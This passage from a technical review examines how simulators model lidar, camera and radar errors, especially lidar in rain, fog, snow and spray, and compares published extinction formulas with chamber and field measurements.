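Engineers cannot compute every error from physics, so they add some at random. A noise model usually adds a random error to the measured distance and removes points at random, which is known as dropout. *LiDAR View Synthesis for Robust Vehicle Navigation Without Expert Labels* (2023) uses a typical version, modelled on the open-source simulator CARLA, that adds a Gaussian error to the position of each point and deletes about 20 per cent of the points. Hanke makes the distance error depend on the surface, because real measurements scatter far more on grass than on a wall. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* (2018) also adds small errors to the beam's angles.

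These models generally treat each point separately, which makes the noise too easy for perception software to handle. A detector uses all the points from an object, so independent errors largely cancel. If each of 100 points has a random distance error of 2 centimetres, their average is off by only about 2 millimetres, whereas a bright surface that shifts all 100 by 2 centimetres in the same direction shifts the average by the full 2 centimetres. Many detectors also group neighbouring points into small boxes called voxels before analysing them, and *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests that this smooths out local random noise.

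Dropout shows the difference more clearly. If each of the 40 points on the pedestrian at 30 metres has an independent 20 per cent chance of vanishing, about 32 points remain on average, and the chance of losing more than half is about five in a million. If instead all 40 points vanish together in one sweep out of five, the average dropout is still 20 per cent, but the pedestrian is invisible in those sweeps.

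*LiDARsim* tested the effect of modelling missing points by training a car detector on simulated data and scoring it on real data. With no points deleted, the detector scored 69.2 out of 100. Deleting a random 10 per cent of points, the correct share on average, raised the score only to 69.4. Deleting points with a neural network that had learned which ones real lidars lose, based on factors such as distance, angle and recorded brightness, raised it to 71.6. A detector trained on real data scored 75.2.

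Errors also persist from one sweep to the next, because a cause such as a dark coat does not change in the tenth of a second between sweeps. If the software misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of sweeps and the misses are independent, the chance that a miss continues through the next four sweeps, making half a second in all, is one in 10,000. If a miss instead lasts half a second on average, that chance is about 41 per cent. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second.

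Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how this affects driving. They replaced the perception stage of the open-source driving software Apollo with the true list of objects, altered by deliberate errors. They made a vehicle ahead switch at random between visible and invisible, and varied the share of time it was visible and the length of each gap. Raising visibility above about 75 per cent did not prevent more collisions. The length of the longest gap had a much greater effect, and the car could cope with low visibility if every gap was short.

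The result was different for a pedestrian crossing the road. The software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object, which erased its estimate of their speed. When this happened in about half the frames, the software could not predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. Brief, frequent errors were therefore harmless when a vehicle was already in the car's path but dangerous when a person was about to enter it. A noise model must reproduce the right duration and kind of error for each situation, and an average detection rate does not include that information.

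Modellers cannot reproduce one source of correlated error. Hanke notes that lidars often label each point as ground, object or invalid, using proprietary software that the manufacturer does not disclose. The thesis therefore takes the labels from the virtual world, where they are always correct, so the test leaves out any labelling mistakes the real sensor would make.

### Cameras and radar

When a car leaves a tunnel, the camera image may be white for several frames until the camera adjusts its exposure, and at night a long exposure blurs a moving cyclist. Headlights and low sun scatter in the lens and wash out nearby detail, and a drop of water on the glass bends and blurs what is behind it. If a simulator leaves these effects out, it tests how well the software detects traffic lights and pedestrians on cleaner images than a real camera would produce.

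Models of the image sensor are fairly mature. *VisionSIM* simulates exposure time, motion blur, random noise, saturation and rounding to a limited number of brightness levels, and engineers can set each to match a particular camera. Glare and drops are harder to model because they depend on the lens, its coating and the dirt on it. Jungerman and colleagues observe that general-purpose robotics simulators still tend to assume an ideal camera in good light.

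Radar is the hardest of the three sensors to simulate. A radar at 76 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, more than 4,000 times that of lidar light, so many surfaces that scatter lidar light reflect radar like mirrors. Radar signals bounce between the road, guard rails and other vehicles before they return, an effect called multipath. This can make the radar detect a nonexistent car on the far side of a guard rail. It can also reveal a vehicle hidden by the car ahead, when the signal passes beneath that car. A simulator that follows only direct echoes therefore fails to reproduce these false alarms and some real detections.

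According to *RadarGen* (2025), programs that solve Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, model radar accurately but are too slow for real-time use. Practical simulators approximate the waves by rays, and faster ones derive the radar signal from the depth image that a graphics card produces. All of these methods need people to build the virtual objects by hand. Rays travel in straight lines, whereas radio waves bend around edges. Jungerman and colleagues give this as a reason their simulator, which models eight other kinds of sensor, does not yet include radar.

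## Physical models of lidar in rain, fog, snow and spray

Rain affects lidar in two ways. Drops between the sensor and an object scatter light out of the beam, which weakens the object's echo. If the echo falls below the detection threshold, the lidar misses the surface, producing a false negative point. Drops close to the sensor also scatter light back, and the lidar may report one of them as an object, producing a false positive point. Fog, snow and spray have the same two effects in different proportions.

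### Weaker echoes and false ones

Rain multiplies a surface's relative power in clear air by an exponential loss on the way out and back. With d for the distance, since R stands for the rain rate in this section, the formula becomes

relative power = ρ × cos a × e^(−2αd) / d²

The extinction coefficient, α, is the fraction of light that scattering and absorption remove per metre. If α is 0.0016 per metre, a surface 100 metres away returns 73 per cent as much light as it would in clear air.

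The strength of a drop's echo depends mostly on its distance from the lidar. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) treats a drop as a small mirror that reflects about 2 per cent of the light striking it and fills only part of the beam. In the paper's example, the beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre, so it is 15 millimetres wide at 5 metres. A 2-millimetre drop at that distance covers 1.8 per cent of the beam and has a relative power of about 0.000014.

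That is above the threshold of 0.00001 in the clear-air example. It is also above 0.000011, the relative power of the echo in this rain from a surface 85 metres away that reflects 10 per cent of the light. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo will therefore show a point 5 metres ahead and nothing at 85 metres. At 10 metres the same drop returns a sixteenth as much light, too little to detect.

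The sensor's design also affects how many false points it records. Many lidars send and receive light through separate openings, and close to the sensor the receiver's field of view doesn't fully cover the beam. This suppresses echoes from the nearest drops. *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems* (Rasshofer, Spies and Spies, 2011) gives a formula for the overlap, which is complete within 10 metres in most sensors. Lidars that send and receive along the same axis don't suppress these echoes, so a model that leaves out the overlap will give the wrong number of false points for one design or the other.

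### Counting the drops

To calculate either effect, a simulator needs the number and size of the drops. Most models start from a distribution that the meteorologists Marshall and Palmer published in 1948:

N(D) = 8000 × e^(−4.1 × R^(−0.21) × D)

N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre per millimetre of diameter, D is the drop diameter in millimetres and R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. Small drops greatly outnumber large ones, and the share of large drops increases with rain rate.

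Adding up the drops between 0.5 and 6 millimetres in diameter gives about 890 per cubic metre at 10 mm/h and about 1,800 at 50 mm/h. A beam with a radius of 5 millimetres and a length of 78 metres has a volume of 0.0061 cubic metres, so it contains an average of five or six drops at 10 mm/h and 11 at 50 mm/h.

The formula describes an average over many samples of rain, but a lidar pulse passes through a single sample in less than a millionth of a second. Rasshofer and colleagues found that the exponential curve does not hold over such short times and prefer a gamma distribution, which has more adjustable parameters. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), a study of vehicles that share their lidar data, uses a log-normal distribution capped at 6 millimetres.

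### The Warwick model

In 2021 researchers at the University of Warwick published a rain model, built in Unreal Engine, a game engine, that runs in real time inside a driving simulator. For each beam, the program casts a ray and computes the echo from whatever surface the ray meets, weakened by the rain. It then draws the number of drops in the beam at random from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the number of drops per cubic metre times the beam's volume.

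If the draw gives at least one drop, the program adds up the light that the drops return and chooses an output as follows.

| Surface in the beam's path | Drops drawn | Strongest echo | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Surface | Point on the surface |
| Yes | One or more | Surface, above the threshold | Point on the surface |
| Yes | One or more | Rain, above the threshold | False positive point at the first drop; surface missed |
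| Yes | One or more | Below the threshold | No point; surface missed |
| No | One or more | Rain, above the threshold | False positive point at the first drop |
| No | One or more | Below the threshold | No point |

A beam that travels 78 metres meets an average of 5.5 drops, and only about one such beam in 240 meets none, so the comparison determines the result for nearly all of them. It also applies to beams that point at open sky, which many models leave out. Kilic and colleagues' program, for instance, alters only the points in an existing recording, so it cannot add a false point where the original beam never returned.

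The Warwick team tested the model in a virtual scene with a car 23 metres away, a rock at 47 metres and a building at 78 metres. The simulated lidar sent out 57,600 beams per sweep. In dry weather 36,642 of them returned a point, including 134 from the car, 738 from the rock and 2,101 from the building. The team then simulated rain of 10 and 50 mm/h with relative detection thresholds of 0.00001, 0.000005 and 0.000001.

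Between 50 and 100 metres, the lidar lost about 40 to 80 per cent of its points in the lighter rain and 80 to 100 per cent in the heavier. False points appeared up to about 50 metres from the car. Lowering the threshold produced more false positives, and raising it produced more false negatives. At the middle threshold, false positives and false negatives together made up less than a quarter of the beams.

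The team did not compare the model with its own lidar in real rain. It reported that the loss of range "roughly matches" published measurements. The middle threshold was a compromise that engineers could later tune to a particular sensor. A published test in light snow had found few false positives, whereas the model predicted more.

The model's simplifying assumption that the beam has a constant width may explain part of that difference. By Kilic and colleagues' formula, a lidar whose beam stays 10 millimetres wide can detect a single 6-millimetre drop at the middle threshold up to about 37 metres away. If the beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre, the limit is about 11 metres.

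Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE-3D*, compared the Warwick model's rain with sprinkler rain on an outdoor test track. They added the simulated rain to point clouds recorded in dry conditions, then ran software that tries to identify the points caused by rain. A small neural network had an F1 score of 99.99 per cent on the simulated rain at every intensity, and between 96.9 and 98.4 per cent on the sprinkler rain. F1 combines the share of rain points found with the share of flagged points that were rain.

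A simpler filter, which removes points unusually far from their neighbours, showed a wider gap, with its output overlapping the true set of rain points by 55 to 78 per cent for simulated rain and 16 to 29 per cent for sprinkler rain. This is probably because the model places each drop independently, so its false points stand alone, whereas wind and uneven spray push real drops together. Perception software will therefore look better at ignoring rain in this simulator than on the test track. Raisuddin and colleagues acknowledge that sprinklers are only a substitute for real rain, but the test revealed a weakness that comparing point counts would miss.

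### Two extinction coefficients for the same rain

The Warwick model weakens the beam with a modified version of a formula by Goodin, Carruth and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS*:

α = 0.01 × R^0.6

At 10 mm/h this gives 0.04. The drop sizes in the same Warwick model allow a separate calculation. According to Miers (1983), in *Review of Calculations of Extinction for Visible and Infrared Wavelengths in Rain*, a US Army report, a raindrop removes twice as much visible or near-infrared light as its cross-section covers. It blocks some of the light and deflects an equal amount that passes close to its edge. Adding this up over all the drops gives

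α = 2 × ∫ (π D² / 4) × N(D) dD = 8000π / (4.1 × R^(−0.21))³

in square millimetres per cubic metre. At 10 mm/h the result is 1,560, which equals 0.0016 per metre. The two coefficients differ by a factor of 25 if Goodin's is also per metre.

The difference has a large effect on range. A surface that reflects 10 per cent of the light and is detectable at 100 metres in clear air is detectable in rain up to the distance d at which d × e^(αd) = 100. That distance is 87 metres if α is 0.0016 and 30 metres if it is 0.04. Both ranges exceed the stopping distance at 50 km/h, but the shorter one would make the lidar nearly useless on a motorway.

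Whether the formula is wrong depends on the unit of α, which Goodin and colleagues do not state. If α were per kilometre, rain of 10 mm/h would weaken the echo from a surface 100 metres away by less than 1 per cent, and range would hardly change. In their simulations, range falls steeply as rain increases, so α must be per metre.

The value is high because Goodin and colleagues fitted the formula to measured lidar intensity instead of calculating α from raindrops. Filgueira, González-Jorge and colleagues had measured that intensity with one lidar, a Velodyne VLP-16, in rain of up to 8 mm/h for *Quantifying the influence of rain in LiDAR performance* (2017). Intensity fell by different amounts for different materials, and least for pavement. Extinction in the air removes the same share of light from every surface at the same distance, so at least part of the loss probably came from the surfaces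 getting wet.

A wet surface can distort such a fit. Suppose a wall 10 metres away reflects half as much light when wet, and the rain in between has no effect. An engineer who attributes the loss to the air will solve e^(−20α) = 0.5 and find an α of 0.035 per metre, close to Goodin's value. If the lidar can detect a dry surface at 100 metres in clear air, this coefficient predicts a range of 32 metres in rain. The correct range is 71 metres, because halving the reflectivity divides any clear-air range by the square root of two.

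Other work on rain supports the lower coefficient. Kilic and colleagues use a formula that agrees with measured extinction to within 25 per cent. Miers gives separate formulas for drizzle, widespread rain and thunderstorms, which differ because the same rainfall can arrive as many small drops or a few large ones. Weinman, Eloranta and Shipley (1974) measured extinction with a lidar in Madison, Wisconsin, and compared the results with rain gauge readings.

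| Basis of the formula | Formula for α | α at 10 mm/h (per metre) | Range of the 10 per cent surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick drop sizes, geometric optics | 0.365 R^0.63 per km | 0.0016 | 87 m |
| Formula checked against measurements (Kilic) | 1.45 R^0.64 decibels per km | 0.0015 | 88 m |
| Drizzle (Miers) | 0.51 R^0.63 per km | 0.0022 | 83 m |
| Widespread rain (Miers) | 0.32 R^0.63 per km | 0.0014 | 89 m |
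| Thunderstorm (Miers) | 0.16 R^0.63 per km | 0.0007 | 94 m |
| Lidar and rain gauges (Weinman) | 0.16 R^0.74 per km | 0.0009 | 92 m |
| One lidar's reported intensity (Goodin) | 0.01 R^0.6 per m | 0.040 | 30 m |

Visibility gives another check on α. People can see roughly 3/α metres through rain or fog, so an α of 0.04 would limit a driver to 75 metres, as in dense fog. An α of 0.0016 gives 1.9 kilometres, which is much closer to what drivers experience in a shower of 10 mm/h.

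Even 0.0016 may be slightly high for a lidar, because raindrops deflect much of the light by only a tiny angle and some of that light still reaches the receiver. *Prediction of Apparent Extinction for Optical-Transmission Through Rain* (1996) calculates this effect and finds excellent agreement with measurements. Goodin's formula may still describe how one sensor's readings changed in one experiment, but it is wrong by a factor of about 20 to 60 as a description of rain in the air.

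### What the wrong coefficient does to a test

Kilic and colleagues tested object detectors trained in clear weather on real rainy scenes from Waymo's public dataset and on clear scenes with simulated rain added. One detector, PV-RCNN, scored 64 out of 100 in clear weather, 42 in real rain, 35 in their own simulated rain and 12 in rain simulated with Goodin's model. The scores of the other two detectors followed the same order.

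The comparison is rough because the rainy and clear scenes came from different drives. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) examines this problem for snow, where other differences between recordings can be mistaken for effects of the weather. Kilic and colleagues drew their simulated rain rates from a distribution that averages 20 mm/h. This is heavy rain, which may explain why their model lowered the score too much.

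They then retrained the detectors on each kind of simulated rain. PV-RCNN improved most with Goodin's rain, scoring 47 in real rain, compared with 45 after training on their own simulated rain. The other two detectors got worse after training on Goodin's. A rain model can therefore improve a detector without being realistic, so better training results are weak evidence that a simulator is fit for testing.

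Goodin and colleagues used their formula to test how far away a car could detect a concrete barrier about 1 metre high on a rural road. Detection range did not change until the rain reached 17 mm/h, and at 45 mm/h it had fallen by only 6 metres, because other limits, such as the spacing of the beams, mattered more at such short distances. They concluded that heavy rain was not particularly important for this system. Weaker extinction would strengthen this conclusion. However, their model leaves out false positives because earlier studies found them very unlikely, so the test cannot show whether the car would brake after mistaking a raindrop for an obstacle.

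The same coefficient makes the Warwick results hard to interpret. If the virtual building at 78 metres reflects half the light, its relative power in rain of 10 mm/h is 0.000064 with an α of 0.0016. That is about six times the highest of the three thresholds, so nearly all its points should remain unless a raindrop returns a stronger signal. With an α of 0.04, its relative power is far below even the lowest threshold and every point is lost. The reported loss of 40 to 80 per cent lies between these two results. At 50 mm/h, the physically calculated α is 0.0043 and the building's relative power is still four times the highest threshold, yet the model lost at least 80 per cent of the points at that distance. The modified formula, the comparison with raindrops, or both must therefore remove far more points than extinction alone would.

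An engineer who trusts a simulator that overstates extinction in rain may exclude moderate rain from the operational design domain without good reason, or spend months working on a loss of range that real sensors don't have. Reducing the simulated extinction can correct the range, but it doesn't fix errors in the rest of the model.

### Fog

Fog contains less water than rain but blocks far more light. Strong advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a colder surface, is one of Rasshofer and colleagues' standard cases. It has 20 droplets per cubic centimetre, most often about 0.01 millimetres in radius. It holds about 0.4 grams of water per cubic metre, compared with 0.6 grams for rain of 10 mm/h, but its extinction coefficient, calculated in the same way, is 0.028 per metre, 18 times as high. This is because dividing the same amount of water into drops a tenth as wide gives ten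 times the total cross-section. The surface with a clear-air range of 100 metres is detectable in this fog only up to 36 metres.

The rule that each droplet removes as much light as falls on twice its cross-section is only approximate for the smallest droplets. Modellers use Mie theory, the exact solution for light scattered by a sphere, to compute how much light a droplet of a given size removes from the beam and how much it scatters back. They then add up the results over the distribution of droplet sizes.

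Errors can enter at this step even when the physics is not in doubt. Rasshofer and colleagues multiply the sum by π/8, while Kilic and colleagues multiply it by π/4. Both use the same formula for fog, which gives the number of droplets per unit of radius. Because the sum runs over diameters, π/8 is correct for fog. For the Marshall and Palmer formula, which gives the number of drops per unit of diameter, π/4 is correct. If Kilic and colleagues' program follows the formulas as printed, its fog is twice as thick as intended, and the range in strong advection fog is 25 metres instead of 36. Verification would not catch this mistake if the specification contains it.

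Engineers often calculate the effect of fog from visibility instead of modelling the droplets. Visibility here is the distance over which a beam loses 95 per cent of its light. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the extinction coefficient is α = 3 / visibility, or 0.06 per metre at a visibility of 50 metres. Rasshofer and colleagues add a second coefficient, β = 0.046 / visibility, for the light that fog scatters back. They compared the resulting echoes with measurements at visibilities of about 50, 100, 150 and 200 metres and found very good agreement.

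Backscattered light matters more in fog than in rain because fog droplets are too numerous to act individually. Every stretch of fog returns a little light, and the receiver adds up everything within half a pulse length. Suppose the pulse lasts 5 nanoseconds, visibility is 50 metres and a pedestrian whose clothes reflect 10 per cent of the light stands 20 metres away. The pedestrian's echo has a relative power of 0.000023, more than twice the detection threshold, but the echo from fog 5 metres from the sensor has a relative power of 0.000048. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo therefore places a point in the fog and misses the pedestrian.

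Kilic and colleagues' simplified fog program leaves out this backscatter and would show the pedestrian at 20 metres. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) includes it. Its program multiplies each echo in a clear-weather recording by e^(−2αd), then adds the fog's own echo along the same beam. The simulated point clouds show a half circle of false points around the sensor, as a real foggy recording does. An earlier program that placed false points by a rule of thumb did not produce this pattern. Kilic and colleagues criticise that program for spreading false points evenly along the beam, although drops near the sensor are much more likely to cause them.

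There is still no standard method for simulating lidar in bad weather. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that camera simulation has a more established approach, and that one lightweight lidar model was meant to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. Those measurements give little support for using the model at 80 metres. The study prefers the physical approach and applies the same fog to camera images and lidar data. If only the lidar data were fogged, a vehicle's software would receive a clear image and a foggy point cloud of the same street, and could rely on the camera more than real fog would allow.

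Two fogs with the same visibility can return different amounts of light because their droplets differ in size. Rasshofer's model can't represent this difference because it keeps the extinction and backscatter coefficients in a fixed ratio. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) therefore uses Mie theory to compute both coefficients from the droplet size distribution.

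Real fog also drifts in patches. *Fog-FWL* (2026) simulates fog plumes of uneven density in front of objects in CARLA. It computes the full waveform of the returning light, including light that scatters several times inside the fog, which simpler models ignore. A recorded waveform may contain a weak echo from a car after a strong echo from the fog, so software can try to detect the car. To keep the calculation manageable, the program allows light to bounce off only one solid surface.

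### Snow

Snowflakes are much harder to model than drops because they are not spheres, and their density varies a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Rasshofer and colleagues give rough formulas for the extinction coefficient in decibels per kilometre, where R is the equivalent rain rate after melting:

- dry snow: α ≈ 15R + 1
- wet snow: α ≈ 2R − 0.1

At a snowfall rate equivalent to 2 mm/h of water, α is 0.0071 per metre in dry snow and 0.0009 in wet snow. The surface detectable at 100 metres in clear air is detectable at about 64 metres in dry snow and 92 metres in wet snow. A weather setting that specifies only the amount of snow leaves out most of this difference.

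Flakes are also larger than drops and reflect more light, so they cause more false points. Rasshofer and colleagues used a lidar that sends and receives along the same axis, and recorded up to 2.5 false detections per second per square metre of ground about 5 metres in front of the sensor during heavy snowfall. Filters that track detections over time can remove many false points, but they delay the response to a real obstacle or raise the threshold for detecting one. A simulator without false points therefore makes the vehicle react faster than it would on a snowy road, even if no objects are missed.

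Kilic and colleagues simulate snow with almost the same program they use for rain, placing large particles at random along the beam. Their formulas treat the particles as spheres, so they cannot reproduce the shape of real flakes. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that the simplifying assumptions of physical models often miss part of the interaction between lidar and weather, and combines physics with a neural network. It applies the method to KITTI, a well-known set of driving recordings made with an older spinning lidar.

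### Spray

A vehicle on a wet motorway throws up a cloud of droplets that can last after the rain has stopped. Rasshofer and colleagues model strong spray as 100 droplets per cubic centimetre, with a most common radius of 0.004 millimetres. The calculation used for fog gives an α of about 0.016 per metre, ten times the figure for rain of 10 mm/h. Twenty metres of this spray would weaken the echo from a vehicle beyond it by almost half. Rasshofer and colleagues warn that spray varies strongly around these values, and suggest starting from recorded echoes and using the models only to adjust them to other conditions.

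The spray cloud is also dense enough to return a cluster of points with roughly the position and speed of a vehicle. Models that treat drops independently cannot reproduce this, so Vargas Rivero (2024), in *Simulation of LIDAR sensors in real environmental conditions*, simulates spray with a particle system, a technique from computer graphics. Each particle represents a concentration of drops large enough to cause one detection, which reduces the number of particles enough for the simulation to run in real time.

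To check the model, Vargas Rivero drove one car behind another on a wet road, recorded the spray with lidar and measured the water depth. The correlation between the simulated and real spatial distributions of detections was between 0.5 and 0.73. Even at 0.73, the simulation accounts for only about half of the variation in where the detections occurred.

Spray is also a good case for mixing simulated and real data, because placing an obstacle in the spray behind a moving lorry to test detection would be dangerous. Vargas Rivero put a virtual object into the simulated spray, extracted the points it returned and added them to real recordings of spray. A classifier trained on the combined data can learn to tell solid objects from water. Whether it would recognise a real object in spray still depends on how realistically the simulated spray obscures the virtual one.

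### What one rain rate leaves out

Engineers usually set the rain in a simulator by its rate in millimetres per hour, but two showers with the same rate can contain very different drops. In one storm that Miers describes, the estimated concentration of small drops fell by a factor of four within about half an hour, while the rain rate stayed between 5 and 6 mm/h. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes describing rain by the joint distribution of drop size and fall speed, from which the rain rate can also be calculated. Measuring this distribution would show when a rain rig delivers the right amount of water in drops of the wrong size.

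Rain also varies from place to place. *Multiscaling analysis of high resolution space-time lidar-rainfall* (Mandapaka, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2009) found structure in rainfall down to 2.5 metres and one second, the limits of its data. On the track that Raisuddin and colleagues used, wind made a nominal rainfall rate of 10 mm/h vary between 8 and 14 mm/h within the first 80 metres.

Such variation hardly changes the total extinction along a beam. If half the path has rain of 2 mm/h and the other half 18 mm/h, α averages 0.0014 per metre, compared with 0.0016 for a steady 10 mm/h. The variation matters more close to the sensor, where a gust can cause false points in many neighbouring beams for several consecutive sweeps. Drops simulated independently for each beam and sweep almost never produce such clusters.

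The rain rate also doesn't measure how wet surfaces are. Water darkens some materials and makes others glossy, so many of them return less light. Programs that add falling rain to a recording from a dry day, such as those of Raisuddin and Kilic, leave the road, clothes and cars dry. Filgueira's measurements suggest that wet surfaces can matter as much as the rain in the air, and that their effect differs by material. A road may still be wet an hour after the rain ends, but a simulator that follows the rain rate will treat the weather as clear.

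Water and dirt on the sensor's cover are a separate problem because they move with the vehicle. If a wet film lets through 70 per cent of the light in each direction, it leaves 49 per cent of the echo and cuts the range from 100 metres to 70, a greater loss than 10 mm/h of rain causes in the air. A film on only part of the cover affects the same directions in every sweep, so a pedestrian approaching from one of them can remain undetected for seconds.

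Vargas Rivero considers a general model of this effect impossible, since what sticks to a cover depends on the cover's shape and material. Vargas Rivero instead measures the optical properties of real dirt samples and turns them into textures that a ray tracer can place on the virtual cover. For rain, fog and snow in the air, the thesis uses a statistical model fitted to nine months of data from a stationary outdoor lidar. It avoids a general physical model here too, partly because manufacturers rarely disclose all of a sensor's internal parameters.

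## Measurements of real lidar in bad weather

Published formulas for extinction in rain differ by a factor of about 25. When measured in artificial rain with realistic drops, lidar echoes weakened about as much as expected from the drop sizes, and far less than Goodin's formula predicts. Most of the tests took place in chambers or halls with targets less than 30 metres away. In natural rain, researchers have recorded lidar data together with a rain rate only up to about 20 mm/h.

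### Early tests outdoors and in a chamber

Filgueira and colleagues, whose readings underlie Goodin's formula, pointed their Velodyne VLP-16 at six outdoor areas. They took the rain rate from a nearby weather station and assumed that it applied at the sensor. Rain changed the measured distances little but sharply reduced the number of points and the intensity of the returns.

Researchers can control the weather in test chambers, such as the 30-metre one in Clermont-Ferrand where the French public agency Cerema produces rain and fog. *Weather Influence and Classification with Automotive Lidar Sensors* (Heinzler, Schindler and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of two lidars there, a VLP-16 and a Valeo Scala, in rain of 55 mm/h. Neither lost many points on a car 19 metres away. On a pedestrian dummy at 18 metres, the VLP-16 kept 72 per cent of its dry-weather points and the Scala kept nearly all.

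At a rain rate of 55 mm/h, the drop-size formula predicts that an echo from 18 metres keeps 85 per cent of its strength. Goodin's formula predicts 2 per cent, which would put the echo from a dummy that reflects 10 per cent of the light below the detection threshold used in the earlier examples.

In *Automotive LiDAR performance verification in fog and rain*, Kutila, Pyykönen and colleagues (2018) found that two lidars in the same chamber detected a dummy at 12 metres almost as well in rain of 33 and 55 mm/h as in dry air. A 24-gigahertz radar detected a traffic sign at 20 metres in every condition but never detected the dummy, even in dry air, so such radar cannot replace lidar for finding pedestrians in bad weather.

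### Lighter rain that blocked more light

Montalban, Reymann and colleagues (2021), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars*, aimed five lidars at an 80 per cent reflective panel 23 metres away. They raised the nominal rain rate from 20 to 120 mm/h. The table compares intensity readings from two of the sensors, as a share of the dry value, with the predictions of both formulas.

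| Nominal rain rate | Velodyne VLP-32 | Ouster OS1-128 | Predicted from natural drop sizes | Predicted by Goodin's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm/h | 40% | 10% | 90% | 6% |
| 30 mm/h | 80% | almost 80% | 87% | 3% |
| 90 mm/h | 30% | almost 0% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 120 mm/h | 50% | 25% | 71% | 0.03% |

The echoes were weaker at 20 mm/h than at 30, and weaker at 90 than at 120. Montalban and colleagues attribute this to the nozzles. Operators change the rain rate by switching rows of nozzles and adjusting the water pressure, and they calculate the rate from the water flow and the floor area. At 20 mm/h, the nozzles in use produced a mist. A disdrometer, which measures the size and speed of individual drops, recorded many drops about 0.6 millimetres wide falling at about 1 metre per second, whereas natural drops of that size fall at about 2.7.

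Slow drops stay in the air longer, and small ones block more light for the same amount of water, as in fog. For drops of a single size, the extinction coefficient is

α = 3 × rain rate / (fall speed × diameter)

For the mist this gives 0.028 per metre, about twelve times the value for natural rain at 20 mm/h. The panel's echo should then keep 28 per cent of its strength, which lies between the two sensors' readings.

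The disdrometer confirmed the nominal rate and found drops like those in natural rain only at 30 and 120 mm/h. At 30 mm/h, the measured intensity is close to the drop-size prediction. At 120 mm/h, the echoes are weaker than that prediction but roughly a thousand times stronger than Goodin's formula predicts. A wet panel may explain part of the shortfall from the drop-size prediction, and a sensor's reported intensity is not always proportional to the light it receives.

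The measurements therefore support the drop-size formulas for natural rain, but in the mist Goodin's formula comes closer to the Ouster's reading. An engineer who calibrated a simulator only in the mist would choose the wrong formula for natural rain on the road.

The number of points can also stay the same when the signal weakens. In rain of 120 mm/h, the Velodyne returned as many points from the panel as in dry air, but at half the intensity. The panel was bright and close, so its echo stayed above the detection threshold. A dark object further away might have gone undetected.

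The number of false positive points depended heavily on the sensor. At a rain rate of 20 mm/h, an AEye lidar that reports up to four echoes per pulse returned about 2.5 points from the rain for every point it had returned from the dry panel. For a Cepton lidar that reports one echo per pulse, the ratio was below 0.05 at every rain rate. To predict false positive points, a rain model must include how the sensor selects and filters echoes.

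### Fog

The standard fog formula, α = 3 / visibility, agrees well with the chamber data. At 80 metres' visibility it predicts that the panel's echo keeps 18 per cent of its strength, and three of the four lidars with intensity data reported about 20 per cent. The fourth, the Velodyne, reported about 50 per cent, and its readings fell as the fog cleared, which Montalban and colleagues could not fully explain.

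The sensors differed more in how weak an echo they could detect. As the fog thinned, the Livox and AEye lidars first detected the panel at a visibility of 30 metres, the Ouster at 40 and the Velodyne and Cepton at 50. By the formula, the panel's echo at 30, 40 and 50 metres' visibility was 1, 3 and 6 per cent as strong as in clear air.

Lidars stop detecting dark objects much sooner. Jokela, Kutila and Pyykönen (2019), in *Testing and Validation of Automotive Point-Cloud Sensors in Adverse Weather Conditions*, placed a plate with 5 per cent reflectivity 20.5 metres from several lidars. One of them, a VLP-16, never detected the plate, even at a visibility of 50 metres.

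Heinzler and colleagues found that the VLP-16 mostly missed the pedestrian dummy at visibilities of 50 to 60 metres, and that neither sensor detected it below 40 metres. At visibilities of 20 to 30 metres, the car still returned 36 per cent of its usual points to the VLP-16, helped by the reflectors in its tail lights. A simulator that gives the whole car a matte surface would therefore lose the car too early as visibility falls. If it gave the pedestrian an average car's brightness, it would keep detecting the pedestrian after a real sensor had stopped.

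### Longer wavelengths and blown snow

Most automotive lidars use light of about 905 nanometres. Some use 1,550 nanometres, at which eye-safety rules allow much more power. Kutila and colleagues built a 1,550-nanometre lidar to match a 905-nanometre Ibeo Lux as closely as possible and compared how the two lidars' echoes weakened as fog thickened. Both lost similar proportions of their signal, so the longer wavelength did not penetrate fog better. Its advantage comes from the higher power it allows. The experimental lidar's pulses carried about 1,000 times as much energy as the Ibeo's.

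This may explain why the AEye, a 1,550-nanometre sensor, kept all its points on the panel in rain of up to 80 mm/h and 80 per cent of them at 90 mm/h. It also reports four echoes, which could have helped. But TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* notes that water absorbs more light at 1,550 nanometres. Heinzler and colleagues cite calculations in which 905 nanometres performs better when wet surfaces are included and power is ignored. A simulator therefore needs to include both the pulse energy and the effect of wet surfaces at the sensor's wavelength.

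Jokela and colleagues tested lidars on an airport runway in northern Finland at about −4 °C because, they said, nobody had built an artificial snow chamber for such tests by 2019. Their car drove in the cloud of powder snow thrown up by a vehicle 15 to 25 metres ahead. The Ouster and Velodyne lidars returned almost no points from the snow, but their point clouds were empty ahead of and behind the car. A Robosense lidar was also blocked in both directions, and it returned a dense cloud of false points around the car. A snow model that always adds false points would therefore be wrong for two of these three sensors. The researchers judged the point clouds by eye and did not measure how much snow was in the air, so the test cannot supply an extinction coefficient.

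### A virtual lidar beside a real one

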